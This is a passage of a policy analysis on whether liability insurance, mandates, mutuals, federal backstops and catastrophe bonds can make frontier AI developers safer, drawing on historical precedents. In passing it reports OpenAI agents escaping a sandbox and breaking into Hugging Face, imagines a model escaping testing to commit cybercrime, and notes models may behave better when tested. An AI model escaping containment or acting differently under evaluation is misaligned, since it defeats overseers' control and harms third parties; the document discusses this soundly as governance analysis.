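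Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz answered in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that insurers do try to reduce moral hazard, but that most of this work only offsets a problem insurance itself creates. In the paint factory example, insurance took away the owner's reason to buy sprinklers, and the insurer's discount restored it. The discount cut the yearly chance of a fire from 2% to 1%, but the neighbours were no safer than if she had never been insured. Counting only the discount's effect would therefore overstate how much the insurer improved safety.

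Abraham and Schwarcz also argue that competition discourages insurers from investing in safety. If an insurer pays for research that makes its customers safer, a rival can offer those customers a lower premium without having paid for the research. Customers with little risk left may even stop buying insurance. Ben-Shahar and Logue had argued that insurers still have reason to invest, because any loss they prevent after collecting the premium adds to their profit, and lower risks let them cut prices and win business.

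Neither side denies that insurers have sometimes reduced harm, but they disagree about how often. A fair test would compare an insured industry with the same industry without insurance, which researchers can seldom observe.

### Boilers and reactors

Supporters of AI insurance often cite Benjamin Franklin. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist credit him with solving Philadelphia's fire crisis through insurance that rewarded safer buildings. Dattani and Kvist co-founded the AI insurer AIUC, and Trout was consulting for it. But Philadelphia also had volunteer fire companies, including one that Franklin founded 16 years before his insurer, so insurance can't explain all of the improvement.

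Steam boilers are a better test. In April 1865 the boilers of the steamboat *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi, and more than 1,000 people died. The next year, a group in Connecticut founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company. The company inspected boilers before insuring them and regularly afterward, and it spent a large part of the premiums on these inspections. It also published a journal about explosions and their causes, which helped owners who weren't its customers.

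Careful owners were probably more willing to let an inspector in, so the boilers it insured might have exploded less often than others even without inspections. Explosions also remained common for decades. In 1905 one destroyed a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killing 58 people. Massachusetts then wrote rules for building boilers, and in 1915 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published a code that states gradually made law. Explosions became rare in the following decades, though steel and boiler designs also improved. The insurer's greatest contribution may have been its knowledge of why boilers fail, which lawmakers could then apply to uninsured owners too. Many states still accept an insurer's inspection in place of their own.

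Nuclear power had specialist insurers from its early years. American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), a pool of ordinary insurance companies, covers harm to the public. Trout reports that ANI employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants regularly and bases each plant's premium partly on the results. Yet ANI was already insuring the industry when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979. Trout concedes that this gives sceptics a point, though nobody can say how many such accidents would have happened without ANI.

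The accident turned the public against the whole industry, and plant owners realised that each could suffer for another's carelessness. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants, grades them and makes recommendations. They also set up Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by its policyholders. A plant has to belong to INPO to buy a NEIL policy, and INPO's inspections now affect its premium. Unplanned reactor shutdowns, a common measure of how well a plant is run, fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two by the early 1990s.

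Insurance was only one reason for this. INPO relies mainly on pressure from other owners, backed by the federal regulator's power to close a plant. Trout cites an account in which INPO got two top executives dismissed by passing damaging information to the regulator. The regulator had also tightened its own rules, and owners lose money whenever a reactor stops.

NEIL covers the owners' own losses, such as a ruined reactor or the cost of buying replacement power. An accident that endangers the neighbours usually ruins the reactor as well, so an insurer that protects the reactor protects the neighbours too. That overlap is weaker in AI. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without damaging anything OpenAI owned.

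The public can't read INPO's grades. In 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the regulator to withhold INPO's reports, because INPO had supplied them voluntarily and didn't normally publish them. Secrecy may well make plant staff more candid with inspectors, but it also means that neighbours learn little about a plant's safety from the fact that it has insurance.

### Anaesthesia

*Liability and Liability Insurance* (2014) points out that doctors buy virtually complete liability cover with high limits. They would hardly need it if courts applied negligence law perfectly, because reasonable care would always be cheaper than risking a lawsuit, and a careful doctor would owe nothing. One likely reason they buy it is that both courts and good doctors sometimes make mistakes. Malpractice premiums have also usually depended much more on a doctor's specialty and location than on her own record,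 so a careless doctor saved little by improving.

Anaesthesia is the best-known exception. In the early 1980s, claims against anaesthetists were unusually expensive, because a patient who stops getting oxygen can die or suffer brain damage within minutes. Harvard's teaching hospitals jointly owned an insurer, CRICO, whose claims records showed the problem. In 1985 a committee of the hospitals' anaesthetists wrote minimum rules for monitoring patients. Among other things, an anaesthetist had to stay in the room throughout and check blood pressure and heart rate at least every five minutes. The profession's national society adopted similar rules the following year.

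John Eichhorn, who helped write the rules, later counted the serious anaesthetic accidents among relatively healthy patients at these hospitals. He found ten in 757,000 cases before the rules and one in 244,000 cases afterwards. This is encouraging, but there would have been about a one-in-five chance of a result at least this good even if the rules had made no difference.

Insurers also helped by sharing data. Seventeen of them let researchers read their files on closed malpractice claims. The reviewers judged that better monitoring would have prevented about a third of the injuries, though such judgments are easier to make with hindsight. In 1993 a trial with 20,802 patients tested the pulse oximeter, a clip that measures oxygen in the blood. The device gave staff many more warnings of low oxygen, but the trial found no significant difference in complications or deaths. Deaths were so rare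 that even a trial this large could have missed a real benefit.

Anaesthesia has become much safer since then, though better drugs and training arrived in the same years. Doctors carried out most of the safety work, but insurers showed them which problems to investigate. Insurers could do this because families had sued, and each claim identified the doctor and patient and included a written record of the treatment. An AI insurer would have similar files for lawsuits over chatbots, but not for a cyberattack by a criminal who secretly used a model.

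CRICO is a captive, a kind of insurer discounted in the previous section because it pays claims with the developer's own money. But several hospitals shared CRICO, so each had a reason to worry about the others' carelessness. A captive that insured only one AI developer would have no other members to worry about that developer's carelessness.

### Police forces and company directors

American police officers who violate someone's rights rarely pay the damages themselves. Their town pays, and most small and medium-sized towns buy insurance or share the risk with other towns in a pool. John Rappaport interviewed people in this business for *How Private Insurers Regulate Public Police* (2017). He found that some insurers draft rules on car chases and the use of force, train officers, review a department's practices and press police chiefs to deal with officers who attract repeated claims.

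Insurers' strongest threat is to withdraw cover. In 2010 the city of Maywood, California, lost its insurance after a series of lawsuits and disbanded its police force. The largest cities escape this pressure because they can pay their own claims. Google, which is richer than any city, could also pay its own. Rappaport's evidence clearly shows that some insurers supervise the police, but it can't show how many injuries that supervision prevented.

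Tom Baker and Sean Griffith expected to find directors-and-officers insurers supervising companies in a similar way, since these insurers have a reason to prevent the misconduct that shareholders sue over. For *The Missing Monitor in Corporate Governance* (2007), they interviewed underwriters, brokers and others in the business. The underwriters asked about a company's management before setting a price. After selling the policy, they did almost nothing to monitor the company or improve how it was run.

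Baker and Griffith's explanation is that executives choose directors-and-officers insurance while shareholders pay for it. An executive gains little from a lower premium and has good reason to avoid an insurer that interferes, so insurers compete by leaving executives alone. This counts against David Sacks's suggestion that such insurance could help enforce the White House Accord. An insurer might refuse to pay after a scandal, but it would be unlikely to check beforehand whether a developer's board was reading the company's safety reports.

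Griffith has proposed that companies publish what they pay for this cover, so that investors can compare insurers' private opinions of different managers. Such disclosure would also help outsiders judge AI developers, but federal rules still don't require it.

### Cyber insurance

Cyber insurance is the closest precedent in time and technology, and it began with a change in liability. In 2002 California passed a law that made companies tell people when someone had stolen their personal data. Other states followed, and customers who learned of thefts began to sue. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, cite a 2015 study in which companies that suffered a breach spent an average of $1.07 million each on legal costs and $170,000 on telling customers. Insurers started selling cover for these costs and later extended it to risks such as ransomware, in which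 criminals lock a company's files and demand payment.

In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to make the cyber insurance market grow. It hoped insurers would learn from claims which defences worked and give discounts to companies that used them. Insurers rewrite their policies every year, so they could also keep up with criminals better than officials could.

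According to Schwarcz and Wolff, the market grew but brought few of the expected safety benefits. Many attacks went unreported, so insurers had little data. The data they had soon went out of date, because attackers change their methods when their targets improve their defences. Some insurers may avoid collecting details of an attack, for fear that claimants will obtain them and use them against the policyholder. The interviews about legal privilege, described earlier, support this.

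Insurers also found it hard to judge how secure a customer was. Thoroughly testing a large company's network takes time and expertise, so most insurers send a questionnaire instead. A company can truthfully answer that it encrypts its data even if it does so badly. International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer, told its insurer, Travelers, that it used multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password). After a ransomware attack, Travelers discovered that the company protected only its firewall this way. Travelers sued in 2022 to cancel the policy, and the company agreed to give it up. Travelers could have checked the false answer fairly easily, but it lost no money by accepting it.

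Schwarcz and Wolff argue that most insurers set premiums by a company's revenue and industry because they can't tell good security from bad. An invented example shows how insurers can make money this way without making anyone safer. Suppose an insurer covers two companies with the same revenue in the same industry, and pays an average of $30,000 a year in claims for one and $60,000 for the other. It charges each company $75,000, so claims use up 60% of what it collects. The riskier company could halve its expected claims by spending $15,000 a year on security, but it doesn't because its premium wouldn't change.

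Competition discourages a more careful insurer from entering this market. If a proper inspection cost $30,000, an insurer that inspected both companies would charge the safer one $80,000 ($50,000 plus the inspection), which is more than that company pays now. On a much larger policy, the inspection would be a small part of the premium and could easily pay for itself.

Trout has a more favourable view of insurers' pricing. He looks at loss ratios, the share of premiums that insurers pay out in claims. In 2017 the WannaCry and NotPetya cyberattacks spread around the world, yet the loss ratio on American cyber policies was only 32.4%. The ratio rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, which he attributes to the pandemic, and later returned to its earlier level.

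Neither part of this defence is entirely convincing. Much of the insured damage from NotPetya, including a $1.4 billion claim by the drug company Merck, fell under ordinary property policies, so cyber insurers could have withstood the attack without having priced its risk well. Schwarcz and Wolff date the surge in ransomware claims to 2019 and 2020, so it began before the pandemic. In any case, a healthy loss ratio shows only that premiums covered claims in total, as they did in the example. Trout himself notes that it reveals little about whether insurers charged each company the right price.

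Insurers may have helped make some basic precautions standard. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* argues that multi-factor authentication became standard because insurers were nervous about risks they couldn't assess. Software companies and regulators also promoted it. Still, insurers can require a cheap precaution that plainly works even if they can't price each customer's risk accurately. Trout suggests that AI insurers could similarly require protection against prompt injection, instructions hidden by an attacker in text that an AI agent will read.

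Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurance to repeat the history of cyber insurance. Companies have little reason to report AI failures, the technology changes quickly, and few insurers have the expertise to test it. AI accidents, unlike most cyberattacks, can happen without an attacker, which should make them easier to predict. But Schwarcz and Wolff think rapid development will cancel this advantage outside a few narrow uses. They also note that AI risks are spread across many kinds of policy, which makes it harder for any insurer to specialise.

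Insurers may be able to do more than Schwarcz and Wolff predict, judging by an IBM study the pair cite. In that study, 13% of companies had suffered a breach of an AI system, and 97% of those had no proper access controls for their AI. An insurer could ask for access controls, and check them, without solving any difficult problem in AI safety. Some specialist AI insurers already test their customers' agents instead of relying on questionnaires. In a reply to Schwarcz and Wolff published by the Institute for Law & AI, someone who works for one of these insurers, AIUC, leaves open whether insurers will spread good practices or merely help customers avoid liability.

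In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) would rather have the government require companies to report AI harms and to audit and test their systems early. Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks only in 2022, after a decade of hoping that insurers would collect the data. Schwarcz and Wolff also contrast California's SB 53, which relies on disclosure, with an earlier bill that relied more on liability and that Governor Newsom vetoed.

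Trout replies that crude prices can still do some good. If a premium rises with a developer's revenue or with the number of people who use its agents, the developer pays more to deploy them widely, and may deploy them more slowly. Such a premium wouldn't make each agent any safer, and it would reflect the developer's size, which outsiders already know.

### Why insurance helped in some cases and failed in others

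Trout's 2025 article tries to reconcile these cases. His employer, AIUC, would profit from wider use of AI insurance, but he states that it did not fund the research. The Centre for the Governance of AI and the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative supported the work.

He argues that insurance reduces harm only if the policyholder was taking too little care before it was insured and the insurer can overcome the moral hazard that its own policy creates. The factory owner who bought sprinklers without insurance was already careful, so her insurer could only reverse the carelessness that its policy caused. If she had wrongly believed her factory would never burn, she would have gone without sprinklers, and the yearly chance of a fire would have been 2%. An insurer that knew the real risk and offered her the discount would then have halved that chance. Abraham and Schwarcz's objection would not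 apply, because she would be safer with insurance than without it.

Whether an insurer can overcome moral hazard depends, in his account, on four conditions.

**The policyholder.** Large companies have better records than households, and their premiums can pay for individual attention. People in insurance told Trout that policies with limits above about $100 million get disproportionate scrutiny.

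**The risk.** Insurers do best when losses soon follow their causes and the law is stable. They struggled with asbestos, which causes disease decades after exposure. Clear and strict liability also helps because it leaves less to argue about in court, which gives insurers more reason to reduce claims by preventing accidents instead of helping policyholders win lawsuits. Insurers also need to have anticipated the danger. Life insurers had modelled pandemics and coped fairly well with the coronavirus, while many insurers of business interruption had not and suffered heavy losses.

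Mutual and specialist insurers have the best records on safety. Members of a mutual pay for each other's accidents, so they have a reason to watch each other and share what they learn.

A dominant insurer keeps more of the benefit of its safety research. Suppose a $5 million study would prevent $20 million in claims across an industry. One of five equal insurers would save only $4 million and wouldn't pay for the study, but a sole insurer would. But under negligence law, a sole insurer might not want any of its customers to adopt a better precaution, because courts could then expect the same precaution from all of them.

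Most of the cases fit Trout's account. NEIL is a specialist mutual with large policyholders, and CRICO had several of the same features. Most cyber insurers compete for many smaller customers and face attackers who adapt. But Trout built the account partly from cases like these, so they are weak evidence for it, and he acknowledges that it needs more empirical testing.

The strongest statistical evidence he cites concerns underground fuel tanks, which can leak into drinking water. Some American states ran public funds that paid for clean-ups and charged careful and careless owners the same. When Michigan closed its fund, owners turned to private insurers, which charged more for riskier tanks. Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White found in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (2011) that the switch reduced leaks by more than 20%, preventing over 3,000 leaks in eight years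 and saving more than $400 million.

Trout counts tank leaks among the catastrophic pollution risks where he thinks insurance works best. But those savings come to roughly $130,000 per leak, and his own definition of a catastrophe starts at $100 million. Insurers had also seen thousands of leaks and knew which tanks were risky. The study compared private insurance with a public fund, so it can't show whether owners would have been more careful with no insurance at all.

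### How far AI resembles these cases

Trout divides AI accidents by whether they harm a developer's customers or strangers, and by whether they are small and frequent or large and rare. Most of the examples in the table are his.

| | Harm to customers | Harm to strangers |
|---|---|---|
| **Small and frequent** | A chatbot gives a customer bad advice. Customers notice and leave, so insurers can add little. | A model reproduces someone's copyrighted text. Regular lawsuits teach developers the cost, so insurers can add a little. |
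| **Large and rare** | A coding agent introduces a bug that shuts down many businesses. Developers fear for their reputation but may underestimate the risk. | A model escapes during testing and commits serious cybercrimes. Neither customers nor experience provide much discipline, so insurers could add most. |

He therefore sees the greatest potential in large, rare harm to strangers, which is what developers' catastrophic risk ratings cover. His argument that developers neglect these risks is persuasive, since they are racing each other and have never experienced such a disaster. But insurers haven't experienced one either. Their clearest successes involved boilers and fuel tanks, which failed often enough for insurers to learn what to look for. His evidence on large, rare accidents comes mainly from nuclear power, where the most effective inspections began after the industry's worst accident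 and under a strong federal regulator.

He also recognises that developers won't create the right kind of insurer by themselves, and wants the law to require them to buy cover. Without such a law, frontier AI resembles a different case on almost every condition.

| Condition | Closest case | Important difference |
|---|---|---|
| A few very large policyholders | Nuclear power | In 1979 most plant owners had local monopolies and could share lessons freely, while AI developers compete for the same customers |
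| Ability to manage without insurance | Police forces in the largest cities | Voters can replace a mayor who ignores the cost |
| Who chooses the insurance | Directors and officers | Founders who own much of a company bear more of its losses |
| Loss data and pace of change | Cyber insurance | In AI the insured product itself changes every few months, as well as the attackers' methods |
| Faults an inspector can find | Steam boilers, for access controls and sandboxes | Nobody knows a reliable sign that a model would behave safely outside a test |
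| Type of insurer | Cyber insurance | Developers have no mutual like NEIL, although a few specialist insurers exist |

The table suggests that insurers could make developers' claims more believable soonest by inspecting a sandbox before a developer tests a hacking model in it, much as Hartford's inspectors checked a safety valve. An inspector might have missed the flaw that let OpenAI's models out of their sandbox, but could have asked why models with weakened safeguards had any path to the internet.

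No earlier case resembles inspecting an AI model itself, because a model may behave better during a test, and a new one has no record of ordinary use to compare with the results. A boiler's corrosion is the same whether or not an inspector is present. Police officers may also behave better when someone is watching, but an insurer can compare what it sees with years of complaints from ordinary patrols. With a new model, the first evidence of the most dangerous behaviour could be a disaster that the insurer was supposed to help prevent.

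## Losses too large or too correlated to insure

An insurer can pay for a disaster only if most of its customers are unaffected. A fire or boiler explosion usually harms only a few customers, but a fault in an AI model that thousands of them use might harm many of them at once.

### One fault and thousands of claims

Suppose one insurer covers 10,000 businesses that each use an AI agent, and each agent has a 1% chance a year of making an error that costs $100,000. If the errors are independent, the insurer expects 100 claims a year, or $10 million, and the chance of more than 130 claims in a year is below 1 in 500. With $13 million, most of it from premiums, it can pay every claim in almost any year.

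Now suppose all the agents run on the same model, and there is a 1% chance each year that a fault in the model makes every one of them fail. Each business faces the same risk as before, and claims still average $10 million a year. But if the fault appears, the insurer owes $1 billion, so it needs about $990 million on top of its premiums. If investors want an extra four percentage points a year for risking that money, cover costs each business about $5,000, excluding the insurer's expenses, compared with about $1,012 when errors are independent. Adding another 10,000 customers would make independent claims more predictable, but it would double the bill for the shared fault to $2 billion.

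Real agents fall somewhere between these cases, but Trout and colleagues report that over 80% of deployments depend on three model providers. An insurer with thousands of customers may therefore hold only a few independent risks. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) describes how many customers could suffer losses together, for example if an update makes a model worse for everyone or if attackers discover a trick that works on many agents. To price such losses, an insurer has to know how strongly they are correlated, but there are no past AI catastrophes from which to estimate this. The paper suggests using cloud outages and faulty software updates as stand-ins.

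Those stand-ins are fairly reassuring. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Trout cites estimates that insurers lost between $400 million and $1.5 billion, and early reports that premiums barely rose. But he also lists an estimate that a once-in-250-years cyber catastrophe would cost American insurers $30 billion. Leung and colleagues would accept that they had overestimated the problem for AI if a major model provider's failure caused widespread losses without seriously disrupting the insurance market, but no provider has yet failed on that scale.

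### What a premium leaves out

Insurers have limited liability too. Suppose an insurer with $5 billion in capital collects $200 million a year for covering AI agents. It expects $100 million a year in ordinary claims, and there is a 1% chance each year that a fault shared by many agents will bring $50 billion in claims. To cover all expected claims, it would have to charge at least $600 million a year. But its owners can lose only their $5 billion, so the shared fault costs them an average of $50 million a year. They therefore still expect an annual profit of $50 million while charging $200 million. They would expect the same profit if the fault could bring $500 billion in claims.

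An outsider couldn't work out the chance of a disaster from this premium either. A 0.1% chance would add $5 million to the owners' expected costs. If the chance doubled, the insurer could cover the difference by raising its premium 2.5%, which an outsider could easily mistake for a rise in ordinary claims.

Trout argues that insurers exposed to ruinous losses work hard to prevent them, partly because regulators intervene as an insurer's capital runs low and can eventually take control. This is a good reason to trust an insurer's judgment of losses that would hurt it without destroying it. But insurers often plan for the worst year in 100 or 250, which excludes a disaster with a 1-in-1,000 chance. More often, insurers protect themselves with low limits and exclusions, which keep them solvent but leave them with no money at stake in the worst cases.

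In a passage quoted by National Law Review, Anthropic's October 2026 filing for a share offering similarly warned investors that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate," may have the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Nearly a third of the 335-page filing covers risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

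People in the insurance business agree with this warning, though companies have legal reasons to list every danger in such a document. Kevin Kalinich of Aon, who warned about thousands of claims from one AI provider's mistake, also said that insurers "don't yet have enough capacity" for model providers, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Plan To Use Investor Funds To Settle Multibillion-Dollar Lawsuits*. The warning is compatible with Anthropic's rating of catastrophic risk as "low", because an unlikely disaster can still be far too large to insure.

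### Making developers buy cover

Developers probably won't buy insurance against catastrophes voluntarily. Insurers told Trout that they might sell a few hundred million dollars of this cover for about 6–10% of the limit each year. At 8%, a $300 million policy would cost $24 million a year. A developer that puts the annual chance of a full claim at 1% would expect to get back only $3 million a year. It might pay extra for protection against a loss that could ruin it. But Anthropic could pay $300 million out of its cash, and a $100 billion loss would ruin a smaller developer even with the policy. If only one developer bought cover, it would also bear a cost that its competitors avoided.

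Trout would therefore make cover compulsory, but he thinks the wrong kind of mandate would achieve very little. He compares two versions.

| | Broad and shallow | Narrow and deep |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy | Many developers, and businesses that use their models | The few developers at the frontier |
| What the policy covers | Many kinds of harm, including small and frequent ones | Specified catastrophes |
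| Policy limit | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Insurers can add many | None for threats such as weapons of mass destruction or failures of critical infrastructure |
| Who can provide it | Any insurer, including a developer's own captive | Only financially strong insurers, and no captive that serves a single developer |

Under the broad mandate, he expects several specialist insurers to compete for customers and learn the risk from claims as they come in. That is a sensible way to learn about faulty invoices, but it can't work for a catastrophe that has never happened. Insurers would exclude catastrophes if the law let them, and the richest developers would insure themselves through captives. Outsiders would see that every developer had insurance but learn almost nothing about the risk of catastrophe, which matters most.

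Under the narrow mandate, developers might find no insurer willing to cover them, since Trout expects the market to fail somewhere above $500 million. He would use that failure to push them to form a mutual like the nuclear industry's NEIL. If they refused, the government could make ordinary insurers set up a joint underwriting association, a pool that sells cover unavailable on the market. Trout expects the pool to charge more than a mutual and do less to prevent accidents.

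If one member of a mutual wrongly certified a system as safe, the other developers would lose money, and hardly anyone is better qualified than they are to check the certificate. Trout suggests that developers could lend engineers to the mutual, as nuclear operators lend staff for inspections. But AI developers, unlike nuclear operators, are racing each other to be the first to build a new kind of system. Anthropic removed evidence from METR's report partly because it could help competitors, so it would be reluctant to show the same evidence to those competitors' engineers.

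The sums are also small for companies of this size. If five developers shared a $2 billion loss equally, each would pay $400 million. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), although it had also committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases. A $2 billion policy would add little to what victims could collect from such a company. It would be more useful for funding an independent investigation of the risk, which the insurer would need before setting a price.

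A mutual could also become a cartel. If developers couldn't operate without its cover, its members could keep a newcomer out by declaring it uninsurable. Some of the best safety decisions would also look like a cartel's. If the members all agreed to delay their next models for six months, the public might be safer, but customers would wait longer and might pay more. The government could make the mutual publish its criteria and let rejected developers appeal. Whoever heard the appeals would need enough expertise to judge whether a developer was rejected because it was dangerous or because the members didn't want the competition.

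### How American law insures nuclear accidents

When American companies considered building nuclear power stations in the 1950s, insurers would offer only $60 million of cover for each, and the companies wouldn't build without protection against larger claims. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made owners buy the private cover, added up to $500 million from the government and capped everyone's liability at the total. Congress later replaced most of the government's part with payments from the industry. The Act now has three layers:

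1. Each site carries $500 million of private insurance.
2. If an accident costs more, the owner of every large reactor in the country must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, in yearly instalments of about $25 million. With about 95 reactors, this raises up to $15.8 billion.
3. Above roughly $16.3 billion, the industry owes nothing more. The Act commits Congress to consider how to compensate the remaining victims.

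A company with 20 reactors could therefore owe $3.3 billion for an accident at someone else's plant. It has good reason to care whether other owners' safety claims are true, and INPO's inspections give it a way to find out. But the charge doesn't reward safe operation, because a company owes the same amount per reactor no matter how well it runs them.

The cap saves owners money at the expense of potential victims or taxpayers, so economists treat it as a subsidy, but their estimates of its size vary widely. In 1990 Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell put it at about $22 million a year for each reactor. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected an error in that calculation in 1998 and got about $2.3 million, and in 2008 the Congressional Budget Office estimated $600,000. The size of the subsidy depends on the chance of an accident larger than any the United States has had. Japan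 had such an accident in 2011, and the owner of the Fukushima plant has since paid more than 10 trillion yen in compensation, several times the American cap.

A cap would also affect which AI systems developers release. In the earlier calculation, a developer with $50 billion to lose and a 50% chance of having to pay released a system if the risk was below 8%. With liability capped at $20 billion, it would release at any risk below 20%. In return for its cap, Price-Anderson makes owners give up most of their legal defences after a serious accident, so victims don't have to prove carelessness, and the insurance pays even if a supplier was at fault. If the same bargain made it certain that the AI developer would pay, its threshold would be 10%, only slightly worse than the 8% with no cap. Trout thinks a high cap would do little harm because developers probably wouldn't take many more precautions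 in response to even larger potential damages. He may be right about precautions, but a cap can still lead a developer to release a system it would otherwise have held back.

Copying the Act for AI would also raise much less money, because there are so few frontier developers. If six developers each owed $166 million, the second layer would provide about $1 billion. Matching the nuclear industry's $15.8 billion would require about $2.6 billion from each. The richest developers could afford that more easily than many owners of a single reactor could afford their share, so the small number of developers does not rule out this approach.

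### Terrorism insurance and a federal guarantee for AI

Before September 2001, most American insurers covered terrorism without charging separately for it. The attacks cost insurers more than $30 billion, and they began to exclude terrorism from their policies. Trout concludes from this and similar cases that insurers price a risk fairly well once they have noticed it, even if they know little about it, but can suffer ruinous losses from a danger they never considered.

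Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002. Insurers must offer businesses cover for terrorism, though businesses can decline it. If the industry's losses from terrorism exceed $200 million in a year, the government pays part of the claims. Each insurer first bears losses equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums from the relevant kinds of insurance, and the government pays 80% of the rest. The programme doesn't cover industry losses above $100 billion in a year.

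Suppose an insurer collected $1 billion in premiums last year and an attack costs it $1.2 billion. The insurer pays the first $200 million and a fifth of the remaining $1 billion, or $400 million in all. The government pays the other $800 million. It charges insurers nothing in advance, but in many cases it has to recover its money afterwards through a surcharge on commercial policies. The surcharge rate would be the same for careful and careless building owners.

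The Act made terrorism cover available again, and the government has never paid a claim under it. But it wasn't designed to check anyone's safety measures, and a similar scheme for AI would add little to the credibility of a developer's certificate. If the certificate proved wrong, taxpayers and other policyholders would cover most of the losses without having assessed the system. The insurer would still have some reason to investigate, because it would pay its deductible and a fifth of the losses above it.

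*Reinsuring AI* (2025) combines these precedents in a three-tier scheme. Frontier developers would have to buy private liability insurance, an industry pool would absorb recurring, non-catastrophic losses, and the federal government would reinsure the extreme ones. Under Price-Anderson, nuclear operators pay for each other's largest accidents, which gives them a reason to watch each other. AI developers would instead share the routine losses, which insurers can handle anyway, and the government would cover the extreme losses, where developers' own incentives are weakest.

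The scheme would let the government set conditions for joining, which could make up for this if officials were strict. For example, they could refuse to reinsure a developer that wouldn't let them test its models. But if developers must have insurance and private insurers won't sell it without federal support, an official who refuses that support has in effect denied a licence, even though the paper presents the scheme as an alternative to licensing.

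Some people in the industry want a federal backstop, according to the Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. Specialist insurers told the Journal that the biggest AI companies' liabilities could run to tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. If the government charged less than the expected losses to cover those liabilities, it would weaken the incentive that liability is supposed to create. America's federal flood insurance programme shows how hard it is for a government to charge the full price. Congress long let many owners of risky houses pay less than their expected losses, and in 2017 it cancelled $16 billion of the programme's debt.

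Trout's later article, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), also proposes making the government the insurer of last resort. It argues that a well-designed public programme could work like a tax on the danger that developers impose on others. Suppose a system could do $1 trillion in harm, and the government charges the developer the expected loss before release. If the chance of that harm is 0.2%, the charge is $2 billion. A developer that expects to gain $2 billion from the release would then go ahead only if the risk were below 0.2%, which is the threshold society would choose.

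The difficulty is estimating the 0.2% risk. If officials mistakenly put it at 0.02%, they would charge $200 million and approve a system ten times as dangerous as they believed. The officials would lose nothing personally if they were wrong, and the developer would have an incentive to argue for the lower figure. Trout suggests that prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, might help set the price, but he thinks they need considerable work first.

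### Liability for competitors' disasters

Friedman would rather make the developers insure the public. If one developer caused a catastrophe that it couldn't pay for, the others would have to pay the rest. He bases this on the state guaranty system for insurance, in which surviving insurers cover some of the claims against a failed insurer.

Suppose a developer with $50 billion causes $200 billion in damage. Five competitors would owe the remaining $150 billion, or $30 billion each on average. If they had put the chance of this disaster at 1%, each would have expected to lose $300 million. That would have given them a strong reason to investigate the developer's safety rating before the release, and to object publicly if they thought it was false. Outsiders would still need to ask for the evidence behind an objection, because competitors already have a reason to disparage each other's products.

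The developer that caused the disaster would lose the same $50 billion as before, so Friedman's scheme would make it more careful only if its competitors pressured it. He expects them to negotiate safety agreements, share tools for detecting dangerous behaviour in models, and commission outside audits. He would exempt this cooperation from antitrust law if necessary. But competitors can't inspect each other's models without permission, and his proposal doesn't give them a right to.

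The nuclear industry's experience is discouraging. Reactor owners had been liable for each other's accidents since 1977, but they founded INPO only after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Their share was then just $5 million per reactor, so a $30 billion bill might well prompt AI developers to act sooner. Still, the reactor owners seem to have learned more from the accident than from the threat of paying for one.

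Friedman would divide the bill according to each developer's riskiness, which a formula could estimate from the developer's computing power, model sizes and AI revenue. Anyone can check these figures, but they measure size rather than care, so a large developer with excellent safeguards could owe more than a small reckless one. Sharing the bill could also make developers worse witnesses after a catastrophe, because they would all save money if a court found that AI hadn't caused it. Most of the people who could explain the failure would work for a frontier developer that shared the bill.

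The scheme needs a rule for when the others start paying. If they pay only after the responsible developer has run out of money, that developer has as much reason to be careful as it has now. But bankruptcy could send its staff and models to a less scrupulous buyer, so Friedman suggests the others could lend it the money earlier, to be repaid over time. He also accepts that none of this works if courts rarely hold developers liable.

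### Catastrophe bonds

Investors have far more money than insurers, and some already insure against hurricanes and earthquakes by buying catastrophe bonds. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), by Reti and Weil, proposes similar bonds for AI. Investors would put money into a separate company, which would hold it in safe assets. The developer would pay them a yearly return, called a coupon. If a defined catastrophe occurred, some or all of the money would pay for the damage, and the investors would lose that amount.

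Reti and Weil assume that investors would expect to lose 2% a year and would want a further four to six times that amount for taking the risk. The coupon would therefore be 10% to 14%. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the bonds could cover about $350 million to $500 million. With government mandates and more confident investors, they think the market could grow to $3 billion to $5 billion within years.

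Part of the coupon would depend on a Catastrophic Risk Index, an independent score of each developer's safety practices. Suppose a careful developer paid 10% and a careless one 14%. The careful developer would save $4 million a year on $100 million of bonds, which would hardly influence a company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue. It would save $40 million a year on $1 billion of bonds, enough to pay for a sizeable safety team.

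The investors would lose money if a developer's certificate were wrong, but most couldn't judge it themselves. They would rely on the index, whose staff would have no money at stake unless the rules required it. If developers paid for the ratings and could choose among several raters, the index would have the same conflict of interest that credit-rating agencies had before 2008. The proposal would also require developers to publish safety measurements and submit to outside audits, which would help outsiders even if no one bought a bond.

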